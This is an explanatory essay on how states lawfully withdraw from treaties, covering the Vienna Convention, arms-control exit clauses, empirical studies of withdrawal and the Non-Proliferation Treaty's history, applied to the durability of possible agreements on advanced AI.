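# Treaty withdrawal clauses and the durability of agreements on advanced AI

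## How international law lets a state leave a treaty

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties that limit weapons contain an exit clause, an article that sets out whether a party may leave, on what grounds and after how much notice. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2025 five European states used another to give notice that they were leaving the ban on anti-personnel mines. Draft treaties to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also have exit clauses. How long such a treaty would last depends partly on how easily a party could leave and how much warning the others would get. International law has no separate exit rules for AI, so the rules that govern withdrawal from other treaties would apply.

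States rarely withdraw from treaties, though this is less unusual than the famous cases suggest. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) reports 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. These involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements counted.

Withdrawal is one state's lawful departure from a treaty that continues among the other parties. Older texts call this denunciation. Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. Suspension pauses the obligations while the treaty itself continues to exist. Expiry ends a treaty on a date set in its text, without any party having to give notice.

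### The duty to perform, and the two ordinary ways out

States must keep their agreements (*pacta sunt servanda*) under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the default rules for making, suspending and ending other treaties. Article 27 does not allow a state to use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Under Article 42, a party may leave a treaty only under that treaty's own provisions or those of the Convention. Breaking off diplomatic relations does not count as leaving, and the treaty stays in force unless it cannot work without those relations.

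By May 2026, 119 states had ratified the Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Courts still apply much of the Convention to non-ratifying states as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. There is some dispute over how far each article reflects customary law.

Under Article 54, a state may ordinarily leave a treaty either by following the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. Helfer explains that a state that ignores the terms remains a party, and may well be in breach if it stops performing its obligations. Under Article 44, a right to withdraw applies to the whole treaty, so a state cannot withdraw from selected articles unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

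### Treaties with no exit clause

Article 56 sets a presumption against withdrawal from treaties that have no provision for it. A party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the negotiators evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The party must also give at least twelve months' notice.

The wording was a compromise. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the Convention, had split over the question. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed treating treaties without a withdrawal clause as indefinite, with exceptions for alliances and commercial agreements. Humphrey Waldock preferred to list the treaties that states could leave and those they could not. As Helfer recounts, his 1963 draft let states leave trade agreements, alliances and the founding treaties of international organizations, while boundary, peace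 and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The final text omitted the lists and left the "nature" of a treaty undefined. The lists still suggest that the case for an implied right to leave an AI agreement would be weaker the more closely the agreement resembled a disarmament treaty.

State practice has been inconsistent. The Soviet Union and several of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although its constitution had no exit clause. They later returned, agreed to have their absence described as a temporary pause, and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. When Senegal denounced two conventions on the law of the sea in 1971, Britain objected that no party could leave them unilaterally.

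The best-known test of the presumption came in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty that protects rights such as fair trial and free speech. Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, traces the dispute to a resolution on alleged grave violations in North Korea, which a United Nations sub-commission on human rights adopted on 21 August by 13 votes to 9. The resolution also called on the government to submit a report overdue since 1987. North Korea had warned that it would leave the covenant if the resolution passed. Its notice of withdrawal, dated 23 August, described the resolution as an attack on its sovereignty and invoked self-defence, citing military exercises that the United States and South Korea were holding at the time. The government insisted that it had no objection to the covenant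 itself.

The covenant has no exit clause. In reply, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, adopted *General Comment 26 (61)*, a general statement of the law that follows the two branches of Article 56. On the negotiators' intention, the committee concluded that they had omitted an exit clause deliberately. The covenant allows a state to take back its acceptance of one complaints procedure, and there are exit clauses in a protocol that the same negotiators drafted alongside it and in the convention on racial discrimination adopted a year earlier. On the nature of the treaty, the committee reasoned that the covenant codifies universal rights and is not temporary, and that the rights belong to the people living in a territory, whatever their government later does.

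The UN Secretary-General reached the same result on different grounds. He noted that under Article 54 North Korea could leave if every other party agreed, and he circulated the correspondence to all of them. At least one of the covenant's roughly 140 parties, Denmark, replied that it did not consent. North Korea appears to have given way. It submitted the overdue report in 2000 and took part in the committee's examination of it the following year.

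A committee's general comment does not bind states as a court's judgment binds the parties to a case. Half of this comment's reasoning also does not apply to arms control, because a missile ban is not thought to belong to the inhabitants of a territory. The argument from drafting applies much better. Negotiators know how to write an exit clause, so if they include one in related treaties but not in this one, a state that wants to leave will have trouble arguing that the omission was accidental.

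### Breach, impossibility and changed circumstances

Apart from the treaty's own terms and the consent of the other parties, the Convention recognizes a few events that can release a state. The most important for arms control is material breach, which Article 60 defines as an unauthorized repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can terminate only by unanimous agreement, but a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind in which one state's breach radically changes the position of all the rest. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because a state that has given up a weapon is at a disadvantage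 if a rival has secretly kept it. The United States relied on breach when it suspended the INF Treaty, on ground-launched missiles, in 2019.

Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, knowing the facts, it has agreed that the treaty continues or has behaved as though it accepted this. Governments that tolerate a violation for years while they negotiate therefore run some risk of losing that right.

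Article 61 covers impossibility, which arises when an object indispensable for carrying out the treaty permanently disappears or is destroyed. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances and is worded as a prohibition. A state may not rely on such a change unless the parties failed to foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

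The leading judgment on these grounds concerns a joint system of two dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube for electricity, flood control and shipping. The works were to be at Gabčíkovo, on the Slovak side, and Nagymaros, on the Hungarian side. According to the United Nations' *International Court of Justice Delivers Judgement on Dispute Between Hungary and Slovakia* (1997), Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and then abandoned it, citing grave risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated. That October Czechoslovakia diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water, returning it to the main bed downstream.

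Hungary argued almost every ground the law offers for ending a treaty, and the International Court of Justice rejected them all in its September 1997 judgment in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*. It held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. The treaty had no exit clause and set up a long-term joint investment, so the Court found no implied right to leave, and Hungary had to rely on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention.

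The Court held that necessity, the plea that a state had to break a rule to avert a grave danger, can excuse non-performance but cannot end a treaty. The obligation may lie dormant while the danger lasts, but it revives when the danger ends.

On impossibility, the judges observed that the treaty itself let both sides readjust the project by negotiation. They added that if joint operation had become impossible, this was because Hungary had not built most of its share. They also noted that the states negotiating the Vienna Convention had considered letting serious financial difficulties count as impossibility and had decided against it.

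Hungary also argued that circumstances had changed, citing political upheaval in the region, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court accepted that political conditions had been relevant in 1977, but found that they were not an essential basis of consent to the treaty, which was about power, floods and navigation. It found that profits might have fallen, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. The growth of environmental knowledge was not wholly unforeseen, because the treaty had articles designed to accommodate it. The Court concluded that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

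Hungary's argument from breach failed because it gave notice too early. Building Variant C was lawful, and only the diversion of the river, five months after the notice, violated the treaty. Hungary had in any case weakened its position by breaking the treaty first. It finally argued that both states had repudiated the treaty and that this had ended it. The Court agreed that both had broken the treaty but held that it remained in force and that the two governments had to negotiate how to carry it out.

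Binder (2022), in *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, concludes that necessity, impossibility and changed circumstances are very limited tools for states with environmental concerns. A state that tried to leave a technology treaty because the technology had changed would probably fare no better. AI negotiators all expect the technology to change quickly, and a court would see a treaty with any procedure for updating its limits as much like the Danube treaty.

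### Notice, second thoughts and remaining duties

A state that relies on one of the Convention's own grounds has to follow the procedure in Article 65. It notifies the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why, then waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If twelve months pass without one, any of them may start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General under Article 66. A party can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice without the other side's consent only if it concerns peremptory norms, the small set of rules that no treaty may override.

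Hungary's 1992 declaration of termination was to take effect after six days. The International Court of Justice found that the Convention's procedural articles generally reflect customary law and rest on a duty of good faith. The Court set no minimum notice period and left the parties to negotiate its length in each case.

A state that leaves under an exit clause follows the timetable in that clause instead. The instrument of withdrawal must still be in writing, and if no head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it, the other parties may ask the envoy who delivers it for proof of authority. If the treaty has a depositary (the government or organization that keeps its official papers), the notice counts from the day the depositary receives it. Under Article 68, the state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. A notice period therefore gives the other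 parties time to prepare for the withdrawal and to persuade the state to stay.

All parties, including the departing state, remain bound during the notice period. When the period ends, Article 70 frees the state from further performance but leaves intact the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party. The state still answers for earlier violations, including any committed during the notice period. When Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, the Inter-American Commission kept its jurisdiction over acts from before the date of exit. Under Article 43, a departing state also remains subject to any duty that binds it independently of the treaty, for instance under customary law. Helfer sees these rules as a deterrent to opportunistic exits, in which a government leaves in order to break a rule the next day. The deterrent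 lasts only as long as the notice period, so a government willing to wait three months may then lawfully do what the treaty forbade.

### The parts of an exit clause

Because the default rules are so strict, a state's ability to leave a treaty depends largely on the exit terms its negotiators write. Helfer cites a 2010 study of 142 agreements, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. Human-rights treaties almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the treaties in the sample have only two parties, so the study is a poor guide to the large arms-control agreements, which normally have exit clauses.

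The clause may limit the grounds for leaving. A party to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needs no particular reason, but most arms-control treaties let a state withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". That wording appears in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and many later negotiators copied it.

The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge whether the grounds for withdrawal exist. Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this leaves. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* argues that general principles of treaty law still set limits. It cites the jurist Egon Schwelb, who conceded that each party interprets the clause for itself but held that it must decide in good faith. That argument is legally sound, but in practice a duty of good faith has little force unless a court or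 council has the power and the will to examine the decision.

Many arms control clauses also require a state to give its reasons for leaving, whereas most exit clauses in other fields require no justification and the usual notice is a formal letter of two or three paragraphs. The 1963 test ban does not require reasons. A state leaving the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968) must describe the extraordinary events and send the notice to the UN Security Council as well as to the other parties. The Biological Weapons Convention (English text in East Germany's *Gesetzblatt*, 1972) has the same two requirements. Notifying the Council puts the withdrawal before the one body that can impose sanctions, although the Council cannot veto the exit.

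The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the day its obligations end. The most common lengths across treaties generally are twelve months and six months. A lock-in period is a set time after the treaty enters into force when no party may give notice.

Wartime limits delay a withdrawal that a state announces during a conflict. The model is the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which cover the treatment of the wounded, prisoners and civilians. If a party at war denounces them, the denunciation takes effect only after peace has been concluded and protected persons have been released and repatriated. Finally, a survival clause keeps some duties binding on a state after it leaves. The clearest examples are in investment treaties, where protection for existing investments continues for another ten, fifteen or twenty years.

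Eight weapons treaties combine these elements in different ways. The ones not yet named are the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (which has not entered into force), the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 (the nuclear ban treaty).

| Treaty and article | Grounds | Reasons required | Who receives notice | Notice period | Other limits |
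|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, IV | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | None | All other parties | 3 months | None |
| Outer Space Treaty, XVI | None needed | None | Depositary governments | 1 year | Lock-in: 1 year from entry into force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, X | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Statement of the events | All other parties; Security Council | 3 months | None |
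| Biological Weapons Convention, XIII | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Statement of the events | All other parties; Security Council | 3 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, XVI | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Statement of the events | All other parties; the treaty's Executive Council; depositary; Security Council | 90 days | Duties under other international law continue, the 1925 Geneva Protocol in particular |
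| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, IX | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Statement of the events | All other parties; the treaty's Executive Council; depositary; Security Council | 6 months | None |
| Mine Ban Convention, 20 | None needed | Full explanation | All other parties; depositary; Security Council | 6 months | No exit during an armed conflict; duties under other international law continue |
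| Nuclear ban treaty, 17 | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Statement of the events | Depositary | 12 months | No exit during an armed conflict |

Apart from the Outer Space Treaty, the later agreements require longer notice of withdrawal: about three months until 1993, six months in 1996 and 1997, and a year in 2017. The two treaties that limit withdrawal during war grew out of humanitarian campaigns, and their limits apply when a government is most likely to want the weapon back. None of the eight treaties has a full survival clause. The chemical weapons and mine treaties mention duties that continue after withdrawal, but a state already owes those duties under other rules, so the passages add little to Article 43 of the Vienna Convention.

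### Two parties or many

The effect of a withdrawal depends on how many states belong to the treaty. If there are only two, the treaty ends when either one leaves, and both are released from its obligations on the same day, including the state that wanted to keep the treaty.

When a state leaves a multilateral treaty, the other parties stay bound to one another and to the treaty's general prohibitions. Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, this holds even if too few parties remain to have brought the treaty into force, unless the negotiators provided otherwise. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for instance, lapses if denunciations leave it with fewer than six parties. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty may be another exception, since it cannot enter into force without certain named states, and one commentator whom Helfer cites assumes that it would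 end if any of them later withdrew.

A remaining party can still be bound by the treaty after a rival it fears has left. Suppose that a treaty requires three months' notice and that state A gives notice on 1 January. A's obligations end on 1 April. Its rival B hopes to change A's mind and waits until 1 March to give its own notice, so B remains bound until 1 June. For two months A may lawfully build what the treaty still forbids B to build. B cannot treat A's departure as a material breach, because A used a right that the treaty gave it, and after the Danube judgment a plea of changed circumstances would be unlikely to succeed. B's safest legal course is to give notice as soon as A does, and to revoke it if A stays.

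## Why states negotiate exit clauses and what leaving costs

Governments negotiating a treaty know that a rival may one day leave it before they can. They could try to prevent this by forbidding withdrawal, but they hardly ever do. One exception is the 1934 treaty on the American lease of Guantánamo Bay, which keeps the lease in effect until Cuba and the United States agree to end it or the United States abandons the base.

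### Insurance for one party, risk for the others

A government cannot know how burdensome a treaty will be in twenty years. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy because it lets a state give up its commitments if cooperation turns out to be worth less than it hoped. With that protection, a state may join a treaty it would otherwise refuse, or accept stricter duties. The clause also protects a state against the behaviour of other members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) points out that a state with a right to withdraw can follow its partners if they leave.

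A state's right to leave a treaty makes the treaty worth less to its partners. If leaving is easy, a partner may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even if no one leaves, states that expect their partners to quit have less reason to spend money on complying. For example, a government that doubts an arms control treaty will last might mothball a missile factory instead of demolishing it.

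Some states will refuse to sign a treaty with very strict exit terms, and Helfer expects that some of those that do sign will break it if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

An exit clause can lead a state to join a treaty it would otherwise refuse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a treaty is worth +10 to state A if conditions stay favourable, with probability 0.8, and −60 if they turn against it. Staying out is worth 0. If A can never leave, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) = −4, so it stays out. If a clause lets A leave when conditions turn, it loses only 5, in goodwill and wasted preparation. It then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = +7, so it joins.

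State B, A's treaty partner, gains 10 if A stays and loses 20 if A leaves, because by then B has given up weapons that A is free to build. If A leaves only when conditions worsen, and the chance of that is 20%, B's expected gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +4, so B joins too.

A leaves more often when exit carries a smaller loss. Suppose that in a quarter of the favourable cases, a temporary opportunity makes leaving worth 12 to A before subtracting the loss from exit. If that loss is 5, leaving is worth 7, so A stays and takes its 10. If the loss is 1, leaving is worth 11, so A leaves. The chance that A leaves then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and B refuses to sign because its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

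| Exit terms for A | A expects | Chance that A leaves | B expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | −4 | 0 | +10 | A stays out |
| Exit costs 5 | +7 | 0.2 | +4 | Both join |
| Exit costs 1 | +8 | 0.4 | −2 | B stays out |

A would most prefer the low exit cost if B accepted it, but B will not, so it is in A's own interest to raise its exit cost. With these numbers, both states join if the exit cost is between 2 and 40.

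Negotiators can also reduce the harm a departure causes. If a longer notice period lets B rearm in time and halves its loss to 10, B expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2 and signs, even when A loses little by leaving. The example assumes that both states know the odds and that A obeys the treaty while it is a member. A state that faced a loss of 60 and had no lawful way out would be strongly tempted to cheat.

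### Bargaining and signalling

States also use the right to leave to press for changes to treaties they would like to keep. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, the 1929 treaty on airlines' liability to passengers, but obtained the changes it wanted and revoked the notice before it took effect. It also left, and stopped funding, the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, in 1984. It later rejoined both. When the World Trade Organization replaced an older trade agreement in the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old treaty and ratified the new one as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept all of it, including terms that favoured the Americans and Europeans, or lose the benefits of membership.

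Helfer uses game theory to explain when threats to leave a treaty work best. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a common language for air traffic control, all states want a shared rule but disagree about which one. Cheating in secret gains them nothing, so a state that dislikes the rule does better to announce that it is leaving and bargain during the notice period. In a collaboration problem, each state gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Arms control is mostly a collaboration problem, which makes a threat to leave harder to interpret. The state may want better terms, or it may be preparing a breakout, a rapid move to the capability that the treaty forbids.

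States can bargain over exit terms. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, treats easier exit as a concession that states can offer a rising power to bring it into an agreement. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years has reason to want the option of reopening the deal. Strict exit terms can test states' intentions, because they deter those that are not serious about complying.

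Partners can also learn something from how a state leaves. A government that could have cheated undetected, but instead announces its withdrawal and gives reasons, shows some respect for the rules. In March 2005 the United States withdrew from a protocol that let the International Court of Justice decide disputes about consular rights, after three cases there about foreigners on American death rows. A State Department spokesman said that the Court had interpreted the consular convention in an unexpected way, but that the United States would stay in the convention and comply with the judgments already given. He also said that 70 per cent of the convention's parties had never joined the protocol. Such assurances are much less credible if the departing state was already secretly violating the treaty.

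### How often states leave, and which treaties

Helfer counted roughly 1,550 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, some state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. Of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 (14 per cent) had lost at least one party, a higher share than for later treaties. Some of these older treaties had probably become obsolete.

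The count combines very different acts, including routine withdrawals such as leaving an outdated labour convention because the state has ratified its replacement. It omits bilateral treaties, threats to leave, and withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect, so it misses much of the bargaining described above.

The low rate of withdrawal is also weak evidence that demanding treaties last. States tend to avoid treaties they expect to leave, and many of the treaties they join require little of them. States might leave a treaty much sooner if it placed heavy burdens on them.

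The main evidence on exit clauses comes from random samples of agreements. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined the 142 agreements mentioned in the previous section, most of which had an exit clause. Koremenos also designed a larger project that samples agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and codes each one by the problem it is meant to solve. According to Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, the project found that longer notice periods are more likely in treaties that address enforcement problems, where each party is tempted to break the rules while the others obey. The project also found that longer lock-in periods are more likely in treaties that address commitment problems, where a government may later be tempted to break its own promise, for instance by seizing foreign investments it had agreed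 to protect.

A notice period gives the other parties time to protect themselves, and a lock-in period bars a government from withdrawing during the first years. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, argues that details such as the notice period stop flexible clauses from undermining the cooperation they were meant to support.

Weapons treaties fit this pattern poorly. They present an obvious enforcement problem, yet four of the eight compared in the previous section require only about three months' notice, while other treaties usually require six or twelve. Their negotiators apparently cared more about being able to leave quickly than about being warned when another state was leaving. Whether three months' notice would be enough for an AI treaty depends on how fast a departing state could add computing power.

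In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 University of Washington thesis, Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, with peaks in periods of upheaval such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. Bang-Jensen trained software to label the treaty texts and tested which features were associated with withdrawal. Precise obligations and delegating authority to an outside body both made exit significantly more likely. Procedures for settling disputes may have made it less likely.

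An AI treaty with exact limits on computing power and its own inspectorate would have both features associated with withdrawal. That is a poor reason to make the treaty vague, since a state has little need to leave a treaty that is vague enough to ignore. The finding on disputes is more tentative but more useful to negotiators. South Africa gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court after a dispute over its duty to arrest Sudan's president, then revoked the notice and planned to use the treaty's dispute procedure to clarify its obligations. Burundi was also in conflict with the Court and went through with its withdrawal.

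The thesis distinguishes pragmatic exits, in which a state leaves to escape the consequences of a violation, from principled exits, in which it leaves because it rejects the treaty's norms. For example, countries with strong women's rights were more likely to leave early twentieth-century labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting women.

This helps to explain why some of the states most prone to leave treaties, even relative to the number they belong to, are among the most cooperative, including Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Helfer describes a 1984 experiment that found the opposite pattern. Players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, could leave for a fixed payment. The researchers expected cooperative players to take it, since they were earning less, but more of the betrayers left. Cooperative players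 seem to have stayed because they cared about the group. Governments leave treaties for more varied reasons, so a withdrawal alone is weak evidence of whether a state is a good partner.

### What a departing state loses

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully faces few legal consequences. Because its exit is not a breach, the other parties cannot use the treaty's own penalties against it. But it loses its vote, its access to shared information and its part in any inspections.

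Other governments can still punish a state that leaves a treaty by cutting trade or aid, but each would rather that another bore the expense. American law allows trade sanctions against countries that defy international whaling rules, even if they have left the whaling convention or never joined it. States have left the convention or threatened to more than a dozen times. Studies that Helfer cites found that the United States had never sanctioned a whaling state for breaking the rules, because its other interests in countries such as Japan and Russia mattered more.

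How easy a treaty can make exit depends largely on whether the remaining members can withhold its benefits from a state that leaves. Members of a trade agreement can deny lower tariffs to a former member, so the agreement can have a generous exit clause. This doesn't work for an environmental treaty, because a state that leaves still benefits from a cleaner sea. When only a few states are involved, Helfer suggests requiring all of them to ratify before the treaty takes effect and then barring exit. The five states around the Caspian Sea did roughly this in 2003, when their negotiators deleted a draft exit clause from a convention on marine pollution.

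Arms treaties differ in how much a state loses by leaving. A state that leaves a two-party missile treaty loses its rival's restraint, whereas a state that leaves a treaty with a hundred members may still benefit from the restraint of the other ninety-nine.

Damage to a state's reputation is harder to measure. Helfer expected the harm to be modest for a state that seldom leaves treaties, follows the rules and can point to changed circumstances. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, tested the effect using records of 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. In 572 cases, one state left while others stayed. Because one exit often prompts more, Schmidt studied only the first from each treaty, 222 in all.

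For each exit, the study compares the treaty's remaining members with states outside the treaty that had a similar record of trade and treaty-making with the departing state. Schmidt counted how many treaties the states in each group joined each year, before and after the exit, that the departing state already belonged to. If only the members' count drops after the exit, the withdrawal is the likely cause.

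Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than states outside the treaty. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of the expected 368. The outsiders' behaviour did not change. All states can see a withdrawal, so if it only revealed that a state was unreliable, the outsiders should have pulled back too. Schmidt concludes that the damage comes from the broken relationship between the departing state and the remaining members.

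To test whether souring relations had caused both the exit and the later drop in cooperation, Schmidt repeated the main analysis as though each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no decline before the actual exits. The drop was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, although this effect was weaker when Schmidt excluded treaties covering both kinds of subject.

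The study's case history is France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Charles de Gaulle had long promised a break with NATO, and the alliance had been preparing for one since 1965. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but they were still angry. When de Gaulle wanted American forces out of the country, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked him whether that included the soldiers buried there. Senior American and West German officials pushed for tougher terms in the negotiations that followed.

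France's allies then joined fewer treaties with it than other states did. Britain used the quarrel to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community, which France had opposed. The Soviet Union saw the rift as an opportunity, and its ambassador said it would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression pact with France. The drop in treaty-making lasted until de Gaulle died in 1970, and by 1972 cooperation was back to its earlier level. A change of leader made little difference in the wider data, so the French recovery may be unusual.

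A loss of this size might deter a government tempted to leave over a minor grievance, but probably not one that believes its survival is at stake. The extraordinary-events clause in most arms-control treaties requires a withdrawing state to assert roughly that belief.

### Why the averages say little about great-power treaties

Only nine of the 222 exits that Schmidt studied were from security treaties, too few for a separate estimate. Schmidt and Helfer both exclude two-party treaties, and so leave out many of the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia limited their nuclear forces.

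A count of ratifications is also a poor measure of what a great power loses by leaving a treaty. A state left behind in a fisheries agreement can turn to other partners, but a nuclear power has only one or two rivals whose restraint matters to it, and it may have to negotiate with them again however badly they behaved. The largest loss to a great power that leaves is likely to come from what its rival then builds, which the count does not capture.

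The finding that states seldom leave security treaties is only limited evidence that a two-party treaty will last, because such a treaty ends when either party leaves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each party to a treaty has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. After twenty years, a treaty with a hundred original members would have lost about a third of them and would normally still be in force. A two-party treaty would have a 55 per cent chance of having ended.

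## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Lawyers still disagree about whether it left lawfully, and the usual count of 191 members includes it.

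The treaty is a bargain between two groups of members. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states and promise to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice.

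### A clause written with China in mind

The wording of Article X comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In 1962, the United States and Britain had proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Nobody expected China to join, and it was likely to test its own bomb soon, as it did in 1964. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) explains that the test ban therefore needed an exit clause, because the US Senate had to approve it and some senators might have insisted that the country be free to resume testing if China began. Both men helped to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Bunn for the United States and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

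The Anglo-American draft therefore listed events that would entitle a party to leave. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) gives three grounds that the negotiators discussed: another party's failure to keep the treaty, a nuclear explosion by an outsider that might endanger the departing state, and an explosion that nobody could trace to a country. Under the draft, a party that wanted to leave could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

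Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected to the list. He held that any country could escape obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted the clause to rest on national sovereignty rather than on a violation. He also wanted to avoid any wording that Beijing could take as a hint about its own plans.

The compromise replaced both the list and the conference with the phrase "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty", which was broad enough to cover a Chinese test without mentioning China. The final clause opens with Gromyko's reference to sovereignty. Hansard (1963), the record of debates in the British Parliament, prints it in full.

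### What Article X added

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They reused the withdrawal clause from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty with two additions. A departing state must also notify the UN Security Council, and its notice must describe the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw.

Brazil and Romania opposed these additions. Brazil argued that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in treaty withdrawals, and that some Council members might not be parties to this treaty. Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons because it considered the content to be the withdrawing government's own business. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the other parties should hear the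 reasons from the withdrawing state itself. Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the negotiations Nielsen and Simpson rely on, called the additions a "brake on hasty withdrawal" that left the basic right to withdraw intact.

Other governments proposed changes to the grounds for leaving, but none of their proposals changed the text. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if the treaty was violated or a third state supplied nuclear weapons to another. Burma wanted states to be able to leave if the nuclear powers failed to disarm in good faith. Brazil proposed that a state could leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its interests. Nigeria would have allowed withdrawal if the treaty's aims were being frustrated, or if a neighbour's refusal to join threatened the regional balance of power. Canada objected that Nigeria's version would delay ratification because states would wait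 to see who else joined.

The vague wording helped to reassure Italy and West Germany, two American allies that feared NATO might dissolve and leave them without protection. They also disliked giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely while the nuclear powers made no firm promise to disarm. The exit clause was partly a concession to them, as was the treaty's initial 25-year term, which the members extended indefinitely in 1995. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify leaving, neither of which would have been covered by a clause limited to violations of the treaty.

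All these scenarios began with an action by another state. Nielsen and Simpson found little sign that the negotiators had considered a member leaving unprovoked, for example because it wanted nuclear weapons of its own.

### The notice of 1993

North Korea's nuclear programme began before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet institutes trained its engineers in the 1950s, and Moscow supplied a research reactor in the 1960s. Moscow also persuaded North Korea to join the treaty in 1985, but the country did not accept safeguards until 1992. Over time it learned to mine and refine its own uranium. It also built its own reactors and a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be used to make bombs.

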